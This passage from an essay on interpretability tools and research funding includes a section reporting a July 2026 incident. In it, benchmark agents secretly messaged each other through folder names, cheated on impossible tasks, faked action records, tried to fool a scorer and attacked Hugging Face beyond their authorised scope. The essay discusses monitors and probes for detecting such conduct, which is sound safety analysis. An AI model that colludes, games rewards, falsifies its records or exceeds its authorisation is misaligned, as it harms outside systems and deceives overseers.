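A tool's method also affects which safety questions it can answer. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish searching a network for concepts chosen in advance from splitting the whole network into parts and working out what each part does. Searching for chosen concepts can't rule out a goal that nobody thought of, but splitting up the whole network could in principle, if the parts accounted for everything the model computes. An SAE's parts don't,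 because its reconstruction x̂ misses some of the original activation x, and the remainder x − x̂ could encode such a goal.

An imperfect search can still be useful. Henry quotes Neel Nanda's view that interpretability can serve as one layer of defence among several, provided it tends to fail in different cases from the others. If people who read a model's output catch 90% of bad cases, and an internal monitor catches half of the remainder, the two together miss 5% instead of 10%. If the monitor catches only cases that those readers already catch, it adds nothing. A vendor could test and sell the modest claim that its monitor catches some cases other checks miss, but nobody can currently guarantee that a model has no hidden goal.

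### The July 2026 attack as a test of the tools

Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had an unusually large body of evidence about misbehaving agents and a strong reason to use every available tool. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the events of 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents stuck with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could contact each other by creating folders in a shared software store and writing their messages as the folder names.

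About 1,200 agents ended up on this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they tried to learn how to fool it, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, largely to look for clues. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

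Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They relied mainly on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and raw written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

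Nothing in METR's account suggests that anyone inspected the model's internal activity. Henry searched METR's 91 pages and the 51 pages of OpenAI's own report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and reports finding none of them. OpenAI may have done such work without publishing it.

The investigators probably didn't need interpretability for most of their questions, because the agents' written reasoning was often frank. One agent noted that Hugging Face's systems were outside what the user had authorised, and many others wrote that the attack was out of scope. According to OpenAI, its existing system for monitoring deployed models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running on this evaluation. This weakens the incident as a case for interpretability, since a simpler tool would apparently have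 caught it.

Henry's objection that a monitor of written text depends on something the agents were already trying to edit is partly right. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that an agent had successfully faked, all in small tests as far as METR could tell. But the agents faked records of their actions and made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. Future agents may try harder to disguise it.

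Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol assistants do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The assistants wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran the other 5% or so of the agents in the incident, and METR acknowledges that it can't rule out that the assistants lied.

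Internal evidence could have provided an independent check here. For example, the investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by humans, but they relied on what the agents wrote and what another AI identified in that text. A linear probe trained to detect concealment from humans might have supported their conclusion or cast doubt on it.

A researcher who has the model's parameters can feed a transcript back through the model and recompute its activity, apart from small numerical differences, so nobody would have had to record that activity during the attack. At Goodfire's speed of 10,000 tokens per second, processing the 1,300 transcripts would take about a week if they averaged 5 million tokens each. Gaps in the transcripts would cause some trouble, and the researcher would need access to the model, which OpenAI had locked away. Keeping a secure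 copy available for investigators would cost little compared with training the model, and it would make this kind of inspection possible after the next incident.

### Causes that lie outside a single agent

Explaining why the agents behaved this way is harder than describing what they did. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they helped each other so readily. Another possibility is that earlier training included impossible tasks and rewarded agents that cheated on them. To test this, OpenAI could train a smaller model twice, once with the impossible tasks and once without, then count how often each version cheats. Checkpoints from the original run could show when the behaviour first appeared, and a probe could show whether an internal sign of it came earlier.

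The scope that METR and OpenAI had agreed did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained the main model. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that in future investigations, independent researchers try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and examine whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

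Some causes of a group's behavior may not be inside any one agent. The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this in 1978 with a crowd on the edge of a riot. In a version with agents, a hundred agents each have a different threshold from 0 to 99, and each joins an attack once that many others have joined. Agent 0 starts, agent 1 follows, then agent 2, until all 100 are taking part. If agent 1's threshold is changed to 2, agent 0 attacks and nobody follows. Someone who inspected the agents one at a time would find the two groups almost identical, and would not know that everyone in one group was about to attack.

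Something like this may have happened in July. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack when one confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation soon passed 90%. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But the discovery also made the attack more useful to each agent. METR had its AI assistants classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The assistants labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and only 21 as wishing to help other agents. The investigators didn't check these labels carefully, but the labels suggest that many agents had their own reasons for joining.

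Agents on the message board also behaved in ways that make sense only in a group. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the rest. One with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Another introduced personal mailboxes because the main list had grown too long, and others copied the idea. To find out which of these things mattered, a researcher could rerun the group without the agent that handed out assignments, with fewer agents, or with the message board closed. These reruns take a great deal of computing, but no probe or SAE can replace them, because the mailbox convention exists in the messages and not in the model's parameters.

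Goodfire's work on reward hacking shows how a tool can affect which part of an incident gets studied. Goodfire opened its September announcement of its probes with the attack, which it called an "unusually stark example" of reward hacking. A probe can be used to look for reward hacking in a single agent, but cooperation among 1,200 agents is much harder to detect with one, and the announcement presents the incident mainly as cheating. That framing is incomplete but fair, because cheating was the agents' main motive and an alarm on any one of them might have been enough to stop the attack. A paper with 18 authors may also have been under way before July. This is only one example, and Goodfire had reasons besides its tools to care about reward hacking.

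### Has research already shifted?

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five leading AI companies and six American universities. Companies increasingly concentrated their research on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, while attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, declined. The study found significant gaps in research on high-risk uses such as healthcare and finance, and on misinformation, hallucinations and copyright.

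This is evidence of a shift, but interpretability products can't have caused much of it, because the papers stop three months after Ember's launch. The gap on hallucinations is also the opposite of what we would expect if customer demand shaped research, because reducing hallucinations is one of the easiest things to sell. Perhaps companies do that work without publishing it, in which case counting papers will miss some of the research that customers influence most.

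Barez and colleagues list opportunity cost among the risks that interpretability poses for AI safety, alongside false confidence, failure in real use and exploitation by attackers. A researcher who spends a year on probes doesn't spend it on other work, such as studying groups of agents or improving security. Barez and colleagues also question whether current methods are good enough for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. If they aren't, the field's popularity could leave much valuable work undone, even if all its papers are correct. Both free and commercial tools would contribute to this.

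The clearest recent change is Anthropic's shift toward work that benefits safety sooner. Lindsey says the team now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic science on how models think and generalise. Tools that translate internal activity into text already contribute to Anthropic's production monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

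Anthropic has moved toward the table's questions about tests and causes. It now gives lower priority to a complete account of a model's workings, which might one day rule out a hidden goal, partly because such an account has proved so difficult. This shift could be seen as an example of the streetlight effect, since the team is leaving a hard question for more tractable ones, though tracing a behaviour to its cause in training isn't easy either. Lindsey also gives reasons why tracing causes is urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also had real incidents to explain, including attacks by AI systems on people's computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

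A vendor's product probably didn't cause this change, because Anthropic builds its own tools. Anthropic's example may have influenced other labs, though. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, and in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda names Anthropic's test-awareness experiment among the case studies that influenced the decision. When one lab's success persuades another, it could be sensible learning or the start of a fashion, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

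### Telling the explanations apart

A change in research topics after a product launch has at least five possible explanations, and several may be true at once. Who we would expect to change first, and when, depends on the explanation.

| Explanation | Who should change first | When |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial tool | People with access to the product | At its launch, with some reversal if the vendor withdraws it |
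| Real tractability | Anyone able to use the method, free or paid | After a convincing demonstration |
| Funders' preferences | People who depend on those funders | After a call for proposals |
| Laboratories' own needs | Staff and contractors of AI developers | After an incident or a new kind of model |
| Fashion | People close to prominent researchers | After a widely discussed paper, whether or not the method works |

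A first test could compare papers on Ember's two Llama models with papers on similar open-weight models that Ember didn't cover, and classify each paper by whether a catalogue of features from one layer could answer its main question. Suppose the share of papers that such a catalogue could answer rises from 10% to 25% for Ember's models and from 10% to 18% for the others. Funders, fashion and general progress should affect both groups, so they would account for the 8-point rise common to both. The extra 7 points might be due to Ember.

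Goodfire released the same SAEs for free early on, which complicates this comparison. The product's withdrawal allows a cleaner one, because afterwards only the 70B model's SAE still had a hosted copy. If hosting matters, feature-based work should have fallen more for the smaller model. SAEs were already out of favour by then, but that should have affected work on both models.

There may not be enough papers for the launch comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference at the usual 5% threshold, a study would need about 820 papers on each group of models before the launch and as many after, or roughly 3,300 in total. Goodfire's records of what users searched for would contain far more data, if the company were willing to share them and users agreed, but they wouldn't include people who never signed up.

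A better study would assign the tool by lottery. Like the Kinect study, it would compare similar people with and without a tool, but people already planning to change direction couldn't select themselves into one group. Suppose 300 safety researchers apply for free access to a hosted interpretability product. Before the draw, each writes a ranked list of the questions they intend to study next year. A third then get the product, a third get the same methods as free software to run themselves, and a third get neither until the year is over. All three groups see the same fashionable papers, incidents and calls for proposals.

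After a year, judges who don't know which tool, if any, each person received compare that person's work with their original list of questions. Groups of 100 are large enough to detect a difference if 30% of people without a tool and 50% of those with the product have dropped their top question. If users of the free software dropped theirs about as often as users of the product, that would suggest that the methods themselves drew people in, while a higher rate among users of the product would suggest that the packaging did.

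The judges could also rate the importance of each listed question before the draw. This would test the claim that products harm safety research, because it would show whether people dropped important questions for easier ones or gave up weak ideas for better ones. The judges may disagree about what is important, and a year is too short to observe lock-in. Researchers who know they are being observed may also stick to their lists more closely than usual, which would make any effect look smaller. Goodfire was reportedly planning grants for safety researchers, which would be a convenient place to try this if more people apply than the company can support.

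## Open tools, public infrastructure and contract terms

A vendor has less influence over researchers who can get a similar tool elsewhere, read its code and keep their results after they stop paying. Free software and shared public computing make these things easier, and a good contract can protect researchers who still prefer the paid product. But someone has to pay for a free tool and choose what it covers.

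### An experiment on a shared model

Northeastern University runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that lets researchers experiment on large open-weight models without hosting them. The US National Science Foundation gave the project $9 million in 2024. Researchers send their experiments through NNsight, free software that works with PyTorch, a toolkit most AI researchers already know.

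Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a small example with Llama 3.1 8B and the unfinished sentence "The truth is the". Three lines of code set three neurons in one layer to a high value, and the model then produces a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". To run this on NDIF:

1. The researcher writes the code on a laptop and adds a setting that sends the experiment to NDIF.
2. NNsight records the operations without running them. It stores them as an intervention graph, which marks where each operation reads a value from the model and where it writes one back. An edit can't depend on a value that the model computes only after the edit, because that would create a loop.
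3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file.
4. NDIF passes it to the chips on which the model is already loaded. If the model is spread over many chips, each part of the cluster gets the whole graph but holds only a slice of the model.
5. The model runs, with the researcher's operations inserted at the marked points.
6. NDIF stores the values that the researcher asked to save, and the laptop downloads them.

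NDIF keeps costs low by letting researchers share one copy of a model. If ten researchers each rent machines for a model with 70 billion parameters, they load ten copies, which take up 1,400 gigabytes of memory. On NDIF, they can all use one 140-gigabyte copy, plus some working memory for each experiment.

Researchers also have more choices with NDIF than they had with Ember. They can read or change activity at any layer, compute gradients and train their own probes. They write the steps of the analysis themselves, so few are hidden. But NDIF's staff decide which models to load, and users have to know how to program.

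A developer could in principle use the same design for a private model, running outsiders' experiments and returning the results without releasing the weights. But a user who can save any value inside the model could also save the weights, piece by piece. The developer would have to restrict what leaves the server, and each restriction would rule out some experiments.

### What European researchers did with it

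*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week pilot of the same system at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Twenty-nine researchers applied, and the organisers accepted 16 from seven countries. The server had eight chips with 48 gigabytes of memory each. A 70-billion-parameter model took five of them, an 8-billion-parameter model took two, and GPT-2 small took one. GPT-2 small needs less than a gigabyte, but the software couldn't put two models on the same chip, so most of that chip's memory went unused.

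Use grew to more than 700 requests in a day near the end, and the system mostly handled the load. Some experiments froze or stopped partway, and downloading recorded activity could take 30 minutes. Participants rated the service 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use. About half estimated that it saved them 10 to 30% of their time, a third estimated 30 to 50%, and one person estimated more than 50%.

These ratings deserve little weight. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback, and the percentages are consistent with only six respondents. The organisers had also picked researchers who needed a lot of computing power. Even if the estimates are right, the effect on what people study might be small. Under the earlier formula, cutting a study's time by 20% raises its score by 25%, which could reverse the ranking of two questions with similar scores but wouldn't make a hard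 question easy.

### Libraries, a website and a collection of SAEs

Researchers with their own computers can run NNsight on them or use TransformerLens, a free library that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022. TransformerLens contains rewritten versions of popular models in which matching parts have the same names, which makes experiments easy to write. But someone has to rewrite each new kind of model before anyone can study it this way, and the rewritten version may produce slightly different numbers from the original. NNsight runs the original model, whose parts may have different names in every model family.

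The *nnterp* library (Dumas, 2025) builds on NNsight and gives the parts of different models standard names without rewriting the models, so a researcher can write an experiment once and run it on more than 50 models. That should make it easier to check whether a finding about Llama also holds for Qwen, and less likely that any one model becomes the standard by habit.

When nnterp loads a model, it also runs some basic tests, such as whether changing the internal activity affects the output. These tests caught a change in Hugging Face's widely used model library on the day it appeared. Before the change, layers in Llama and Qwen models returned a bundle with the activity as its first item. Afterward, they returned the activity itself, so old code that took the first item could get the activity for only the first text in a batch, with no error message. Dumas writes that the change caused silent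 bugs in many interpretability experiments. All this code was open, as the brain-imaging software was, but researchers still needed a test to notice the problem.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so researchers don't have to program or train their own. The first release, in 2024, contained more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3, and few universities could have afforded that much. DeepMind published a second release, for the Gemma 3 family, in December 2025, nine months after its interpretability team had made SAE research a lower priority. People who don't program can browse many of the SAEs' features on Neuronpedia.

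| Tool | What it opens | Models | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNsight and NDIF | Almost any internal value; NDIF also supplies the computer | NNsight works with most PyTorch models, NDIF with the open-weight models it has loaded | Northeastern University, with public funding |
| TransformerLens | Internal activity, under standard names | Models that somebody has rewritten for it | Independent researchers and volunteers |
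| nnterp | The original models' activity, under standard names | More than 50 | Dumas, at Paris-Saclay and the MATS research programme |
| Gemma Scope | Trained SAEs | Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | Google DeepMind |
| Neuronpedia | Labels, search and steering in a web browser | Models for which somebody has contributed SAEs or similar tools | A small team, largely with charitable grants |

Free services can also close. NDIF depends on grants, and the European pilot was part of a master's programme, though the universities involved agreed to keep the server running for selected users. If either shut down, researchers would lose access to the computers but could still run the software elsewhere.

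### Free tools steer research too

With Gemma Scope, DeepMind rather than a vendor chooses which models come with ready-made sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If a study takes three months on one of those models, and an equally valuable study takes six on another model because the researcher has to train the SAEs first, the second yields half as much per month of work, whether or not the ready-made SAEs cost money. A free collection may influence more researchers' choice of model than a paid one, because more people can use it.

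Two of the tests that damaged the reputation of SAEs may be examples. AxBench and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues both relied mainly on Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope. Both groups needed well-trained SAEs from someone else, and DeepMind's were an obvious choice. They could also publish unfavourable results without asking DeepMind. The free release may therefore have narrowed the choice of models while making it easier to find out that the method was weak. Two papers can't establish how common this is.

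The European pilot provides a small record of what people did when several models were free. They mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, and only occasionally the 70-billion-parameter one. The most popular techniques included two established ones: activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes, and the logit lens, which converts a layer's activity into the words the model seems about to produce. Many applicants had hoped to use more advanced methods, including training SAEs, but the service had no built-in support for training SAEs remotely, which sometimes hindered their work.

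Heithoff and colleagues report that when the service's organisers chose among the 29 applicants, whether a proposed experiment could run on the available models and chips "played a decisive role". A researcher whose question needed a different model might have been turned away, and would then not appear in the usage figures. This is some of the most direct evidence that a free tool can affect which questions people get to study, although it comes from one small project with good practical reasons for its choices.

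The participants' preference for small models is harder to explain. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and runs on an ordinary laptop, so free access to a server saved little money. Some participants may have had old code for it or wanted to test an experiment on it first. Slow downloads may also have put people off the largest model. Free access to a 70-billion-parameter model wasn't enough to get most of this group to study it. Participants also asked for newer compact models such as Qwen and Gemma 3, so they weren't simply content with what the organisers had supplied.

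Public services could measure their own influence better. NDIF could publish the number of experiments run on each model every month. When it has room for one more model and researchers have asked for several, it could choose by lottery, then compare the number of later papers on the winner with the number on the others. If papers increased only for the winner, that would be good evidence that hosting a model steers research toward it. The lottery would require few extra resources, though some users would wait longer for the model they wanted.

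Skilled users can also work around a free tool's design choices more easily. Dumas could build on NNsight without negotiating with anyone, and a user of nnterp can add an unusual model by listing the names of its parts. An Ember customer who wanted a second layer depended on Goodfire to provide one. Someone who can't program may find Gemma Scope's choices just as hard to work around as Goodfire's.

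### Chemical probes for neglected proteins

Biologists have tried to use this steering effect deliberately. The Structural Genomics Consortium, a nonprofit that Aled Edwards has led, makes open chemical probes, including some for proteins that few laboratories study. Drug companies, governments and charities fund it. In a test tube, each probe must work at a concentration below 100 nanomolar and be at least 30 times more potent against its target than against related proteins. It must also reach its target in living cells. Where possible, the consortium supplies a similar but inactive molecule as a control, much as interpretability researchers steer a model along a random direction to check that an effect is real.

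The consortium's best-known success is JQ1, a molecule that blocks BRD4 and a few closely related proteins that help switch genes on. James Bradner's laboratory in Boston developed it with the consortium's scientists in Oxford, published it in 2010 and sent free samples to other laboratories. Within about a year, researchers had used JQ1 to show that several blood cancers depended on BRD4, and drug companies later tested similar molecules in patients.

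Research did follow the probe's release, but the probe may not have caused all of it. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline published a similar molecule in the same year, so industry was already interested. Another group identified BRD4 in a genetic screen of leukaemia cells, a method that doesn't need a probe, and then used JQ1 to confirm the result. JQ1 is also famous because it worked so well, which makes it a poor guide to what happens after a typical release. A fairer test would be to pair equally neglected proteins, make a probe for one in each pair, and count the papers on both ten years later.

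Isserlin and colleagues recommended making research tools "in an unbiased way", without favouring popular proteins, and rewarding the scientists who make them. They also concluded that commercial suppliers should sell the tools with no restrictions on use. In their view, then, selling a tool helps it spread, provided the seller doesn't control what buyers do with it. Laboratories can order a probe from a catalogue without knowing the chemist who made it.

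The equivalent in interpretability would be SAEs or linear probes for models and situations that few people study, such as early training checkpoints or conversations among agents. The SAEs that He and colleagues trained for every layer of a Llama model are a small-scale version. Covering everything costs more, and much of the work may go unused. It also works only if the method is sound. Biologists learned about neglected proteins because they had good probes for them, but a complete set of unreliable SAEs could spread the same mistakes to more models.

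### Publishing, exporting and giving notice

Many researchers will still choose a commercial product because it is faster or easier. Their contract can then limit their work, above all by restricting whether they may publish criticism of the product. In the 1980s the computer scientist David DeWitt published speed tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle responded by adding a licence term that barred customers from publishing such tests without permission, and other database companies copied it. A similar term in an interpretability licence could block publication of a comparison like AxBench.

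Vendors have legitimate reasons to want some control over what researchers publish. A paper might reveal trade secrets or explain how to get past a monitor that customers rely on. A contract could give the vendor 30 days to request specific deletions but leave the final decision to the researcher. It could allow a longer delay for security flaws. The vendor would have to pay someone to read drafts and would sometimes have to accept the publication of an embarrassing result.

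Customers also need to be able to export their results. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dan Balsam of Goodfire says that Silico users can examine the code behind a result in detail and share a project for others to copy and extend. This partly addresses concerns about hidden steps, but outsiders need the project in a form that runs without Silico.

The most useful parts of an experiment are often small files. Llama 3.3 70B represents each token at each layer as 8,192 numbers, so the direction used to steer with one feature takes about 16 kilobytes. A researcher with that file could repeat the experiment on NDIF or on a downloaded copy of the model. By contrast, recording one layer's raw activity for a million tokens takes about 16 gigabytes, so a vendor could reasonably charge for exporting it or provide the code to recompute it.

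A vendor worried that a customer could export every feature and rebuild the product could limit exports to the features a project used. For Silico, the instructions that guide the agent are probably more valuable than the record of any experiment. Balsam says Goodfire's researchers wrote the instructions by hand, and credits them for what users call the agent's better research taste. Goodfire could keep the instructions private and still export the prompts, code, settings and failed runs.

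Advance notice would make hosted tools safer for long projects. In the earlier example, with a 5% chance of closure each month, a two-year study had a 29% chance of finishing. If the contract requires a year's notice, any study shorter than a year can finish before the tool closes. The two-year study can finish as long as the vendor doesn't decide to close during the first 12 months, which raises its chance to 54% (0.95¹²).

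A well-funded company can afford to keep an old service running. A 70-billion-parameter model fits on two large chips, and renting both for a year at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $44,000. Staff to maintain and secure the service could easily cost more. A start-up might also object that it can't promise to exist in a year, and a notice period is worth little if the company goes bankrupt. Requiring the vendor to publish its files when a service closes would be cheaper. With that requirement, users of the smaller model in Ember would have kept the feature labels as well as the SAE.

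The contract should also bind any company that buys the vendor. The Information has reported OpenAI's interest in Goodfire, so an acquisition isn't a remote possibility. A buyer might pay less for a company with such obligations, so investors may resist them.

A single laboratory has little power to win any of these terms. DuPont relaxed its conditions on engineered mice after the NIH negotiated on behalf of academic scientists. A large funder of AI safety research could likewise negotiate one contract with a vendor and offer it to all its grantees.

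### Grants from vendors

Goodfire is at least accepting applications from safety researchers for grants. Balsam said in an interview that the company will give researchers, particularly in AI safety and the life sciences, extended access to Silico "for at least some period of time", though it was still working out the details. All customers also pay half price for the first two months, which cuts the first-year bill from $12,000 to $11,000.

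Giving away seats may be expensive for Goodfire, which isn't making significant money at the monthly price it charges. That price covers roughly five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or about $23 to $46 each. A free seat should cost Goodfire less if the recipient has its own chips, because Silico can run on the customer's computers.

These grants address the cost of the tool but may increase the vendor's influence, because Goodfire decides who gets a free seat, and a free seat lowers the cost of studying only the questions that suit Silico. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models, to support safety research on open-weight models. The company suggests topics but welcomes others. Researchers still can't spend the credits on interviews with engineers or on a rival's tool.

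A vendor could give up some of this influence by using a lottery to decide who gets access. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports that the company received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 free ChatGPT seats and is allocating the first 10,000 by lottery among eligible applicants. A lottery for Silico would stop Goodfire from favouring projects that make the product look good. Goodfire might reasonably object that some winners would have weaker projects than the losers.

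Researchers have more choice about what to study when their computing time isn't tied to a particular tool. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* gives safety researchers free use of 80 A100 chips, which they can use for interpretability or something else. This helps most with questions that need computing and least with those that need access to a private model or a good engineer.

### Paying for questions without a buyer

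Free seats and better contracts won't get a tool built if nobody wants to buy it. Grants in other sciences give an idea of what building one would cost. Open Source for Science Fund's *Meet Our Inaugural Cohort* (2026) announced $10.1 million over two years for 18 free software projects in the life sciences, an average of about $560,000 each. A grant of that size would almost cover the $600,000 function in the earlier example, but someone would have to maintain the function after the grant ended.

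Money for open models and data can matter as much as money for tools. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, publishes its models' weights along with the data and code for the later stages of their training. Goodfire used the data and code to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test fixes. Outsiders rarely get such data for a commercial model, but here they could repeat Goodfire's work or use the same data to study other questions. Ai2 presents the project as a success story for its own releases, so it is a favourable example, but an interpretability tool couldn't have traced the behaviour to training examples with the weights alone.

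Public and charitable funders also have biases. Isserlin and colleagues point out that grant reviewers want preliminary results and a clear link to existing knowledge, which favours proteins that biologists already understand. Reviewers often dismiss proposals on unstudied proteins as a "fishing expedition". They could respond the same way to a proposal to look for blind spots shared by all current interpretability methods, since the applicant can't say in advance what the blind spots are. A funder could set aside a fixed share of its budget for such proposals and pay for a few months of exploratory work before asking for results. Most of those projects might find nothing, and the funder would have to defend that to its donors.
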